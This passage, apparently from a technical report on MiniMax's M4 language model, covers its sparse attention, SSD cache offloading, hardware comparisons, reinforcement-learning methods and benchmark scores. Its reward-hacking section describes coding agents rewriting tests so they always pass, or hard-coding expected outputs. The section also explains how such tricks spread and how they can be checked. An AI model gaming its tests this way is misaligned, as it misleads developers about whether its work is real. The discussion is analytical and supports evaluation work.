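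The evidence for very long texts is thinner. The team trained the switched model on another 140 billion tokens of long-context data and tested it at 128,000 tokens. The model scored 72.1 on RULER, against 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 on HELMET, against 46.5. On the document retrieval and ranking part of HELMET, its score fell from 34.6 to 32.5. The team lists the remaining gap in long-context retrieval as something to work on. At a million tokens, the team measured speed but not quality. For agent work, it tested only how well the models predicted the text of tasks, not whether the models could complete them.

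The savings at a million tokens are large. The paper's formulas give the number of operations per token in one layer, for a text of 1,048,576 tokens:

Full attention: 2 × 64 × 128 × 1,048,576 ≈ 17.2 billion
MSA, indexer: 4 × 128 × 1,048,576 ≈ 537 million
MSA, main attention: 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 ≈ 67 million

The 64 is the number of query heads, the 128 is the length of their lists, and the 4 in the indexer's line is the number of groups. The paper does not state the length of the index lists, but a length of 128 reproduces its 28.4-fold reduction.

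The measured gains on Nvidia H800 chips were smaller, 14.2-fold for prefill and 7.6-fold for decoding. Building the index, selecting blocks and reading scattered pieces of memory take time that the formulas leave out. MiniMax's M3 announcement gives different figures, more than 9-fold for prefill and 15-fold for decoding, because it compares M3 with the company's previous-generation model.

M4 addresses two weaknesses in M3's attention design. The first is that MSA's indexer still scans every earlier token, which accounts for about 89% of MSA's remaining work. The second is that M3 used MSA in only 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey. If the other three layers used full attention with the same settings, they would need about 52 billion operations per token at full length, compared with 34 billion for all 57 sparse layers.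 All 68 layers of M4 use sparse attention.

MSA reads less of the cache but does not make it smaller, because a later token might select any block. The index keys make the cache slightly larger.

### What MSA2 changes

M4 uses a second version, MSA2, which has four new parts, according to MiniMax's M4 announcement. MiniMax calls one "KV-sharing Multi-Query Attention". In multi-query attention, all the query heads in a layer share a single key head and a single value head. In the illustration above, this sharing shrinks the cache for a million tokens from 279 GB to 35 GB.

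The announcement does not define "KV-sharing", so it is less clear what this adds. The term could mean multi-query attention, that one list of numbers serves as both key and value, or that neighbouring layers share a cache. The stated saving fits multi-query attention, the simplest reading, because the model in the MSA paper had four key-value heads, and replacing them with one of the same size makes the cache exactly 4 times smaller. But a single list of 256 numbers that served as both key and value would give the same saving.

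Another part is "fine-grained block-sparse attention", which suggests blocks of fewer than 128 tokens. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, a layer can read 16 passages of 128 tokens or 64 passages of 32. Smaller blocks use less of the budget on irrelevant text next to the relevant line. They may also help make up for the loss of separate block selections under multi-query attention. The paper's model had four groups of heads that could each select their own blocks, but a single shared head leaves only one group.

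Smaller blocks take longer to select. In the paper's timings, choosing 32 blocks of 64 tokens took about 2.6 to 2.7 times as long as choosing 16 blocks of 128.

This makes the indexer more important, and MSA2 compresses it. *MISA* (2026), a paper on a similar indexer used by DeepSeek, reports that the indexer's scan dominates the computation per token in fine-grained sparse attention. One way to shorten the scan is to average the index keys of neighbouring tokens and score each small group once, as Qwen Sparse Attention does in Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the survey. If M4 did this with groups of four, the indexer's 537 million operations would fall to 134 million. MiniMax says only that its index is compressed and has multiple heads, so M4 may use a different method.

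A smaller index also saves memory. Storing one index key of 128 two-byte numbers for each token in each layer would take about 17 GB for a million tokens, half as much as the whole cache with one shared head. Grouping tokens in fours would reduce that to about 4 GB.

The last part, "two-layer lookahead index prediction", selects the blocks for a layer while the model is still working two layers earlier. This works because each layer usually changes a token's representation only modestly, so a query from two layers back is a reasonable guide to which blocks the later layer will need. The prediction gives the system time to fetch blocks from somewhere slower than HBM, though it does not reduce the amount of data. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes several Tencent researchers, describes a related idea for DeepSeek's V4 models called Lookahead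 Sparse Attention.

MiniMax reports that MSA2 makes the cache 4 times smaller per token, prefill 4.48 times faster and decoding 8 times faster than "the previous version", presumably MSA. The announcement does not give the text length or state whether the speedups are for attention alone or for a whole model. The speedups probably do not compare M4 with M3 directly, since M4 uses almost three times as many parameters per token.

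At MiniMax's event on 6 December, its founder, Yan Junjie, said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). The article does not explain how MiniMax measured this, so the figure cannot be compared with the 8-fold gain. Yan also said that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation. That matches 2,048 tokens out of a million, so M4 may have kept M3's reading budget. The same budget would be about 2% of a 100,000-token text.

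### How MFlashKV moves the cache to SSDs

Since M4 reads so little of its cache at each step, most of the cache can sit in cheaper storage. MiniMax's system for this is called MFlashKV. It keeps the index and the most frequently used blocks in HBM and puts nearly everything else on SSDs. It works like this:

1. One set of machines handles prefill and computes the keys and values. Another set handles decoding.
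2. The system stores the blocks in a pool of SSDs.
3. During decoding, the index selects the blocks that the model will need two layers later.
4. The AI chip requests any of these blocks that are not already in HBM. It contacts the SSDs itself.
5. The blocks arrive while the model computes the layers in between.

MiniMax released the storage system's code on 7 December, according to 金融界's *MiniMax M4依赖组件MFlashKV开源并适配华为昇腾950DT* (2026). The code runs on Nvidia and Huawei chips, so outsiders can already test it, but they cannot test it with M4 until MiniMax publishes the weights.

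In its own test, MiniMax replayed 768 sessions at once. With SSDs, throughput was 99.3% of what it was with the whole cache in HBM, and the median time per token was 14.2 milliseconds in both cases, according to TechNode's *MiniMax open-sources MFlashKV, shifting AI inference cache from HBM to SSDs* (2026). Using SSDs helps when there are more sessions than HBM could hold. Each request then takes up less HBM, so a machine can serve more requests at once, as 杨 (2026) explains in *MiniMax 开源 MFlashKV*.

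MiniMax puts the price of SSD storage at $1.25 per gigabyte and HBM at $220, which makes SSD 99.4% cheaper. At those prices, the illustrative 35 GB cache would need about $7,700 worth of HBM or $44 worth of SSD. That saving doesn't apply to the whole cost of running M4, because the operator still needs the chips and enough HBM for the weights, the index and the busiest blocks.

Other developers had already moved parts of the cache out of HBM. LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025) describes a system that spreads the cache over several levels of memory and storage, and LMSYS (2026) extended DeepSeek-V4's cache into the computer's ordinary memory. MFlashKV goes further by fetching blocks from SSDs during decoding, layer by layer.

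### When the SSDs would slow M4 down

MiniMax says the lookahead "completely hides" the time needed to select and load blocks behind the computation of the preceding layer. That holds only while loading is faster than computing:

added delay per layer = max(0, selection time + loading time − computing time)

A single read from a fast SSD typically takes somewhat less than 0.1 milliseconds, which is only a little shorter than the time M4 has for each layer. At 14.2 milliseconds per token, each of its 68 layers takes about 0.21 milliseconds on average. At the 120 tokens a second that ifanr's testers saw, each would take about 0.12 milliseconds, assuming the model produces one token per pass.

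The volume of data is a greater risk. With the illustrative single head, 2,048 tokens take about 1 MB in each layer, or 71 MB across all 68 layers. If 768 sessions each had to load this from SSDs every 14.2 milliseconds, the drives would have to supply 3.9 TB a second, which would take almost 400 drives at around 10 GB a second each. If 95% of the selected blocks were already in HBM, about 20 drives would be enough. MFlashKV therefore depends on consecutive tokens mostly selecting the same blocks.

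Several situations could break this pattern:

- An agent moves from one file to another, or returns to something it read hours ago, and suddenly needs many blocks that are not in HBM.
- Too many sessions use the same drives, and their requests have to queue.
- The operator serves fewer users at a time to give each a faster response. Each layer then finishes sooner and leaves less time for loading.
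- One read is much slower than the others. Sessions that share a batch move through the layers together, so they all wait for it. The median in MiniMax's test would not reveal occasional delays of this kind.

When M4 fails to predict which blocks it needs, it could go back for them, which would make the user wait. It could also continue with the blocks it has, which would avoid the delay but may miss something relevant. The second seems more likely, because MiniMax describes the lookahead as part of the attention mechanism itself. In that case, the problem would show up only in tests of accuracy on long texts, not in speed tests.

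### M4 on Huawei against Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia

To show the effect of these savings, MiniMax compares M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. It reports that at an output speed of 100 tokens a second, M4 has 3 times the throughput, measured as the tokens each chip produces per second for all its users together. By MiniMax's figures, the 950DT has half as much HBM as the GB300 and 13% of its computing power.

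The comparison changes the model and the chip at the same time:

| | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax's measurement | No figure |
| Kimi K3.1 | No figure | SemiAnalysis' measurement |

With M4's throughput on a GB300, it would be possible to separate the two effects:

3 = (M4 on 950DT ÷ M4 on GB300) × (M4 on GB300 ÷ K3.1 on GB300)

The first bracket compares the chips and the second compares the models. If M4 ran 6 times as fast as K3.1 on a GB300, the 950DT would be half as fast as the GB300. The 950DT would be faster than the GB300 only if M4 ran less than 3 times as fast as K3.1 on the same hardware.

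M4 very probably has an advantage over K3.1 on any chip, because K3.1 appears to have as many active parameters as K3, which needs about 58% more computation per token than M4, excluding attention. The models' attention also differs. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, 24 of K3's 93 layers use full attention, and the other 69 use linear attention, which summarises earlier text in a fixed-size store. Both designs save memory, and it is not clear which saves more at a given text length.

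The difference in computing power also makes the Huawei chip look weaker than it is for this job. Decoding depends largely on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the 950DT reads its memory at about half the speed of a GB300, not an eighth. Epoch AI now accounts for memory and communication between chips when it rates hardware for running models, as Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

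The comparison also depends on which tokens the testers count. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, gives M4's throughput as 1,589 tokens a second per chip. If the 3-fold claim uses that number, K3.1 ran at about 530 tokens a second per chip on GB300. But SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives 11,814 for K3 on GB300, at a similar speed for each user, which would put Nvidia ahead by a factor of about 7.

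The larger number, 11,814, probably includes input tokens. SemiAnalysis replays real coding-agent sessions, in which more than 95% of the input is already cached, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). Cached input takes very little computation, so counting it greatly raises the total. MiniMax's number, 1,589, seems to cover only the tokens the model writes. Both ways of counting are valid, but the two numbers are not directly comparable.

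Throughput per chip also depends on which chips the testers count. SemiAnalysis warns that some results for systems with separate prefill and decoding machines divide throughput by only one of the two groups of chips. M4 runs on such a system, so if MiniMax counted only the decoding chips, throughput per chip for the whole installation would be lower than its figure.

Software alone can produce a threefold gap. In *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), the company doubleAI reports that its rewritten software for running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's B200 chips reached 3 times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, with the same chip and model. MiniMax tuned M4 and its software for the 950DT, whereas the K3.1 result comes from a third party's general benchmark.

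The name 950DT does not fully identify the Huawei chip. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that the 950DT and its sister chip, the 950PR, come in many variants with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Shan and Patel benchmarked a 950PR, so their measurements do not verify MiniMax's result.

MiniMax's figures support the claim that a 950DT can serve many users at 100 tokens a second each when it runs a model designed for it. For a company short of Nvidia chips, that matters more than whether the 950DT is a better chip than the GB300, which the figures do not show. A fair test of the chips would run M4 on both, with the same sessions and equally well-tuned software. Others could do that once the weights are released.

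### T-Head and other Chinese hardware

M4 also runs on the Zhenwu M890 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company. According to 东方财富网's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026), MiniMax has deployed and optimised M4 on both Huawei's 950DT and M890 "supernodes", which are groups of chips with fast connections between them. The M4 announcement gives no speed for the M890, so it is unclear whether M4 runs as well on it as on the 950DT.

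MiniMax adds that it "hit the power wall" on several kinds of chip during most stages of M4's development, meaning that the chips were limited by how much electricity they could draw rather than by how fast data reached them. This is a sign of efficient use, though MiniMax gives no numbers.

Results from DeepSeek make it more plausible that Huawei's chips can handle this kind of work. DeepSeek's software for those chips generates 138 tokens a second for a single user, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, according to live operating data that Chi and Xu cite. They also report that Huawei contributed to vLLM a plug-in system that lets new models run on its Ascend chips. If the plug-in system works well for M4, operators outside MiniMax could use Chinese chips without first writing their own software for them.

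## How was M4 trained to carry out long tasks?

M4 learned to carry out long tasks mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempted tasks on a computer and a program scored the results. MiniMax trained 28 specialist versions of the model this way and then taught a single model to imitate them all. The company has described the method in some detail but does not appear to have said what data it used or how much.

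In one of MiniMax's own examples, M4 started from an empty folder and built a graphical web browser in 24 hours, with more than 4,000 tool calls and about 120,000 lines of code, according to 凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相* (2026). Pre-training gives a model little practice at such long tasks, because most code on the web is finished and doesn't include the commands, errors and corrections that led to it.

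### How reinforcement learning works for an agent

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good work. M4's specialists all started from the same fine-tuned model, according to 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, an article about M4's technical report. RL then repeats a cycle:

1. The training system gives the model a task and a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it can run commands without affecting anything outside.
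2. The model makes several attempts at the task, each in its own sandbox.
3. A checking program scores each result, for example by running tests on the code.
4. The system compares each score with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The comparison in step 4 gives each attempt a number called its advantage. *MiniMax-M1*, the 2025 paper on which M4's RL algorithm is based, defines it as:

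Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose two of the model's eight attempts pass the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

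Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. When an attempt succeeds after thousands of steps, training reinforces its mistakes along with its good decisions. This tends to even out over many attempts, since mistakes are more common in failures, but long tasks need a lot of attempts and each one is slow.

### Where the tasks come from

MiniMax's fullest account of its training tasks is in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. For programming tasks, the company collected pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, keeping those that had been accepted and included tests. An agent then built a working copy of each project in which the model could run the code.

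The tests supply the score, and MiniMax chose them according to the kind of change:

- For a bug fix, some tests must fail before the fix and pass after it. Others must pass both before and after, which shows that the fix has not broken anything else.
- For a new feature, the model has to pass the tests that the programmers added with it.
- For a speed improvement, the tests must show a stable and significant difference in performance.

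MiniMax kept only tasks where the programmers' own bug fixes passed the tests. It made new tasks out of old ones by planting more bugs or, as Raschka notes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, by merging several changes into one. In *post training experience and insights for agent models*, MiniMax also describes app-building tasks designed with experts, and artificial web-research tasks that take many steps.

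For M4, MiniMax built a system called MSynth, which splits each task into a request, an environment and a verifier that checks the result. 雷峰网 reports that MSynth draws on real work, on skills where the model is weak and on failures in live use. The tasks can therefore change as the model's weaknesses change. MSynth also restores snapshots of users' working folders, with their permission.

### Why MiniMax replaced the usual clipping

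Step 5 has a complication. Attempts are expensive, so the system uses each batch for several rounds of updates, 16 in M1's case. After the first round, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the attempts. The algorithm corrects for this with the importance weight, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one:

r = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

A very large r can make training unstable. The common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) deals with this by clipping. Leaving out a separate penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, it maximises this for each token:

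min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. With that value, if A is positive and r rises above 1.2, the expression stays at 1.2 · A, so the token no longer affects the parameters. The same happens when A is negative and r falls below 0.8.

Clipping affects rare tokens most. A token that starts at 1% crosses the upper limit when it reaches 1.2%, while one that starts above 83% cannot cross it, because its probability cannot exceed 100%. In early experiments, MiniMax found that clipping dropped words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" after the first update. The model seldom wrote these words, but they often mark the point where it rechecks its reasoning and tries something else.

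MiniMax's alternative, CISPO (clipped importance-sampling policy optimization), limits the weight and keeps the token. Its objective is:

J(θ) = E[ (1 / Σᵢ|oᵢ|) · Σᵢ Σₜ sg(r̂ᵢₜ) · Aᵢ · log π_θ(oᵢₜ) ]

r̂ᵢₜ = clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)

Here oᵢₜ is token t of attempt i, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in that attempt, π_θ is the probability the current model gives the token in its context, and E is the average over tasks and attempts. The stop-gradient function sg makes the algorithm treat the capped weight as a fixed number, so the update acts through log π_θ, which is present for every token. MiniMax set ε_low so large that it had no effect and tuned only the upper cap.

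The following example compares the methods on two tokens from a successful attempt with an advantage, A, of 1.73. The numbers show how strongly each method pushes up the token's raw score before averaging over all tokens. This equals the weight times A times (1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. The cap of 2 for CISPO is illustrative.

| | Common token, 50% → 55% | Rare token, 1% → 3% |
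|---|---|---|
| Importance weight r | 1.1 | 3 |
| Push without any limit | 0.86 | 5.04 |
| Push with PPO-style clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Push with CISPO, cap of 2 | 0.86 | 3.36 |

PPO-style clipping and CISPO have the same effect on the common token. For the rare token, PPO-style clipping stops the learning altogether, while CISPO reduces it by a third. CISPO introduces a slight bias because the capped weight no longer fully corrects for the change in the model.

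MiniMax tested CISPO by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model on mathematics problems. It compared CISPO with GRPO, which uses PPO's clipping with the group-based advantage described above, and with DAPO, which raises the upper clipping limit so that fewer rare tokens drop out. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model trained with CISPO scored higher than those trained with the other two methods after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's score in half the steps.

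This is good evidence that CISPO learned faster in that setting, but the setting differs greatly from M4's. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and none involves tools or thousands of steps. MiniMax also found that clipping was especially harmful in M1, which has an unusual mix of attention types that M4 does not share. The company still uses CISPO, which suggests that it works well at M4's size, but MiniMax does not appear to have published a comparison at that size.

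### How much RL M4 received

MiniMax's M4 announcement puts RL compute at 20% of pre-training compute. ITBear's *MiniMax IO谈M4* (2026), reporting on a talk by MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, instead puts the RL system's use at 20% of the company's total computing power. The written announcement is more reliable, and Huxiu also gives a fifth of pre-training compute. Both articles report that MiniMax plans to raise the share to 50%. Yan said that the gains from RL were still far from their limit, but this can't be confirmed until the next model is available.

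MiniMax's other figure, 30–40% of research compute for RL and evaluation, is compatible with the 20% because the larger figure covers all of the company's research and includes evaluation.

If M4's pre-training took the 10.7 million chip-hours estimated earlier, its RL took about 2.1 million. That would be roughly eight times the 258,000 or so used for M1's RL, although M4 has only 1.4 times as many active parameters.

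### Keeping thousands of chips busy

MiniMax runs its reinforcement learning on a system called Forge. The first version, used for the M2 models, separated the model, the training program and the agent software. MiniMax could therefore train a model inside an agent program whose internals it could not see, as long as the program sent its requests to the model. This lets MiniMax train a model with the same kind of software its users have.

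Forge also had to handle attempts of very different lengths. If the trainer takes attempts in the order they started, a slow one holds up all the others, but if it takes whichever finish first, it trains mostly on short and easy tasks. Forge therefore lets the trainer take finished attempts out of order, but only within a limited window of the queue.

An agent resends its history at each step, so the records of one attempt repeat much of the same text. Forge also saves computation by merging these records into a tree and processing each shared part once. SemiAnalysis reports that MiniMax says this makes training about 40 times faster. That figure is plausible for long tasks. If each of n steps adds the same amount of text, separate records contain (n + 1)/2 times as much text as the merged version, or 40 times as much for a 79-step attempt.

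M4 needed a larger version of Forge, MiniMax's reinforcement learning (RL) system. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes RL on a 3-trillion-parameter model with a million-token context window, using a cluster on the scale of 10,000 AI chips. The M4 announcement also mentions "million-scale sandboxes", which could mean a million running at once or a million over the whole run.

At that size, even rare failures happen constantly. If each of a million sandboxes had a one in 100,000 chance of failing each hour, about ten would fail every hour, and a day-long task might never finish. MiniMax says it built fault tolerance into the training and inference software, the clusters and the sandboxes, so that a single failure no longer interrupts training.

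If the system generates attempts on one kind of chip and trains on another, the two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The importance weight r then moves away from 1 even though the model has not changed. MiniMax had a similar problem with M1, when a mismatch between the generating and training software stopped the scores from rising until the team fixed it. MiniMax lists "correctness" as a priority for M4, alongside stability and efficiency, and avoiding such mismatches is probably part of what it means.

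### Training with 4-bit numbers

M4's RL also used 4-bit numbers to save memory and computation, 雷峰网 reports. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 values, and RL changes each parameter very little at a time. If a parameter is 1.0 and the next available value is 1.5, an update to 1.02 would round back to 1.0, and the model that generates the attempts would never receive it.

One of MiniMax's remedies is random rounding. In the example, 1.02 has a 4% chance of becoming 1.5 and otherwise becomes 1.0, so the average is still 1.02. Over billions of parameters, this preserves enough of the small changes. The other is to start training from a high-precision copy of the fine-tuned model's weights.

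### How MiniMax merged the specialists

A developer can train one model on all tasks at once, or train separate specialists and combine them afterwards. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes both as standard approaches and notes that updates for different tasks can interfere with each other when one model is trained on all of them at once. Microsoft AI (2026) trained three specialists for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, one for scientific reasoning, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety.

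MiniMax used 28 specialists. It counts them as 28 domains in its announcement, whereas 雷峰网 describes 28 task tracks in at least seven domains, so some specialists probably cover neighbouring tasks. Each track had its own tasks, environments and scoring rules. MiniMax could train them in parallel on separate clusters, which suits a company that gets its chips from several suppliers. It could also add a track without repeating the training for the others.

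To combine them, MiniMax used multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). A single "student" model attempts a task in its own way, and the specialist for that kind of task then rates the tokens the student wrote. In the standard form of this method, the training signal for each token is:

log π_specialist(token) − log π_student(token)

Both probabilities are calculated from the same preceding text. If the student gave a token a 20% chance and the specialist would have given it 60%, the signal is ln(3), or +1.10, and the token becomes more likely. If the specialist would have given it only 5%, the signal is −1.39, and the token becomes less likely.

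This has two advantages over ordinary RL. The student gets a separate signal for each token, whereas a task's final score gives only one signal for the whole attempt. It also gets feedback on the situations it creates, including those that follow its mistakes, which it would rarely see if it only copied the specialists' best work. The method also takes relatively little compute, because the specialists do not have to carry out the tasks again.

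Long attempts still take a lot of compute, so MiniMax first trained the student on only the opening part of each attempt, then extended that part in stages once learning had settled. On three benchmarks, DeepSWE v1.1, ProgramBench and AutomationBench, the student matched or slightly exceeded the specialists using about 40% of the GPU-hours that full-length training would need.

MiniMax also changed a setting of the optimizer, the program that turns training signals into parameter changes. The average signal then moved from about −0.060 to −0.048, which means that the probability the specialists gave the student's tokens rose from about 94% to about 95% of the probability the student gave them. The student had therefore come close to the specialists on typical tokens. The results are encouraging, but three benchmarks cover only a few of the 28 tracks and do not show whether the student lost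 some of the other specialists' abilities.

### What MiniMax has not disclosed

Although MiniMax gave the number of pre-training tokens for M2, it does not appear to have done so for M4, or to have published the make-up of the data or the total compute. The 20% for RL is therefore a share of an unknown amount. The usual rule of 6 × active parameters × tokens gives a range:

| Assumed pre-training tokens | Pre-training operations | RL operations at 20% |
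|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 29.2 trillion, as for M2 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

According to Huxiu, Anthropic said that most of its Claude training runs this year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. M4's training very probably did too, since reaching that number would have taken more than 200 trillion tokens. But outsiders cannot tell whether MiniMax used far less compute than its American competitors or about as much, so they cannot check how efficient its training was.

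The missing data also makes M4's test scores harder to interpret. Many programming benchmarks use problems from public GitHub projects, and so did MiniMax's training tasks for M2. Without a list of the projects used for M4's training tasks, nobody outside the company can rule out an overlap with the benchmarks.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether MiniMax trained M4 on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice Anthropic accused it of in February. Publishing the weights would not settle this, because they do not record where the training text came from.

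### Reward hacking

RL reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the developers wanted it. A coding agent might change the tests so that they always pass, or write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. This well-known problem is called reward hacking.

The update itself does not guard against tricks that count as successes. If one of the two successes in the earlier group of eight was honest and the other a trick, both have an advantage of +1.73. A trick that is easier to find than the real solution will appear in more attempts, so training will reinforce it more often. Distillation could then pass the habit from a specialist to the final model.

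MiniMax wanted to train M4 to use fewer tokens, but penalising only reasoning tokens can lead a model to write less at each step and take more steps, which may not reduce the total cost. MiniMax therefore penalised both reasoning tokens and the number of steps. In tests on DeepSWE, total output fell by about 20%.

MiniMax reports a check for reward hacking. Before a task enters training, it passes through an automatic review called Mill, in which an author builds the task, a solver attempts it independently, and a reviewer examines the result. According to 雷峰网, Mill removes tasks whose tests are too lenient or reject valid solutions, and those where a model could earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the tests. The M2 models had some protection too, because a bug fix also had to pass the tests that the code had passed before the fix.

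Mill can catch obvious flaws, but training exposes flaws far more thoroughly than a review does. Suppose a model finds a trick that exploits a flaw in one of every 1,000 attempts. A single trial by the solver would miss it 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 training attempts, there is a 63% chance that the trick turns up at least once, and RL then makes the model more likely to use it again.

Checking the tasks also does not measure how the finished model behaves, and MiniMax does not appear to have published how often M4 cheats. Outsiders could measure this through the API, without the weights. They could give M4 programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution can pass, and count how often it passes.

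## How capable is M4, and what does it cost to use?

M4 is about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model before it, and costs less than half as much per task. Both score 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The best closed models score at least 11 points higher. M4's tokens are cheap for a model of its ability, but it uses a lot of them and takes longer than most comparable models to finish a task.

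### MiniMax's own results

In its announcement, MiniMax says M4 is "at the intelligence frontier of both Chinese and open-source models" on most of the tasks the company observed. M4 ranked first among Chinese open models on 27 of the 30 scores MiniMax published, which cover programming, scientific research and systems engineering, general agent work, chip design, and finance and business. The rivals it beat include Kimi K3.1, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3, according to Paul (2026) in *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware*. 财新网 notes that M4 remains behind the leading closed models from abroad.

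A count of first places doesn't show how large each lead is. MiniMax also used three public benchmarks to check its progress while merging M4's specialists. A developer that does this tends to choose methods that suit those benchmarks, even if it never trains on their tasks.

M4 scored 38.2 on Posttrain Bench v1.2, an AI research benchmark that tests how well an agent can improve another language model by training it further. Paul reports that MiniMax considers this score close to those of the leading closed models. MiniMax has a practical interest in this skill, since M2.7 was already doing part of the work on its own experiments in March.

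### Independent test results

Artificial Analysis published its results for M4 on 5 December. Version 5 of its index, introduced in October, gives office work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each (Artificial Analysis, 2026). About 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. Developers cannot easily train on these, deliberately or by accident, so they are a better check on M4 than public benchmarks.

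Scores for three of the nine tests appear in 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026):

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | M3 | M4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Change a real program so that its maintainer would accept the result | 15% | No figure | 33% | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Complete a task at the command line | 10% | 2% | 56% | 68% |
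| Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete a scientific research task at the command line | 15% | Under 1% | 43% | No figure |

The index weights are from October and may have changed slightly since. If they have not, M4's lead over Kimi on FrontierCode adds 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 points to its index score, and its deficit on Terminal-Bench subtracts 12 × 0.10 = 1.2 points, so the two cancel out. M4 therefore looks like the better choice for changing existing software and Kimi for command-line work, though both have the same overall score.

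FrontierCode is the most encouraging result for MiniMax. M4 beat GLM-5.4 (28%) and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max (26%), and because the test is private, overlap between MiniMax's training tasks and public GitHub projects is unlikely to explain the lead. M4 still failed two-thirds of the tasks.

M4 scores 28 points higher than M3 on the current index, where M3 scores only 19. This index is much harder than the versions M3 was tested on in June. The two Terminal-Bench tests account for about 12 points of the gain. Both require many steps, which fits MiniMax's emphasis on reinforcement learning for long tasks, though M4's larger size may also have helped.

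Huxiu reports that M4 also leads the open models in the Agent and Code rankings of Arena, a website that ranks models by users' preferences. These rankings reflect qualities that automatic tests miss, such as whether a web page looks good. Showy work can also raise a model's rank, and Huxiu's reviewer found that M4 tends to use elaborate animations.

The evidence is less clear for financial work. 中财网's *MiniMax M4引爆国产模型拐点* (2026), which summarises a broker's research note, reports that M4 scored 63.7 on a finance index from the evaluation company Vals AI and describes it as having caught up with Kimi K3.1. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of research tasks for financial analysts, Claude Fable 5.2 led in November with 69.47%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon (68.56%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (67.85%). M4 is about six points behind Fable if the finance index consists only of this test, but the scores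 are not comparable if the index combines several tests.

### How far M4 is behind the closed models

These were the leading scores when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 on 27 October, with M4's December score added:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
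| MiniMax M4 (December) | MiniMax | 47 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |

Artificial Analysis has since revised the index slightly, and Kimi's score rose from 46 to 47. The October and December scores are therefore roughly comparable, and they put M4 11 points behind Opus 5.5. M4 is probably further behind today's best model, because Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2.

Huxiu puts M4 12th overall, behind eleven closed models. Artificial Analysis ranks it 41st among 99 models in its price class, where the median score is 43. The two rankings probably differ because Artificial Analysis lists the same model several times at different reasoning settings.

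Artificial Analysis also labels M4 as proprietary for now because MiniMax has not published the weights. Once MiniMax publishes them, M4 will tie with Kimi K3.1 Pro for first place among open-weight models, unless a stronger one comes out first. Huxiu's reviewer has heard that other Chinese developers have postponed their next models until January.

The move to version 5 of the index widened the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. The new tests are harder and more of them are private, so open-weight models may have looked closer to the frontier on the old index than they were. M4 has barely narrowed the 12-point gap, since it only matches Kimi's score.

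Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said on 5 December that a successor called M4.1 was in development and that the company had found a way to expand reinforcement learning further. He expected M4.1 to narrow the gap to Claude Opus 5.5 but would not promise that it would pull ahead, 凤凰网 reports.

### What reviewers found

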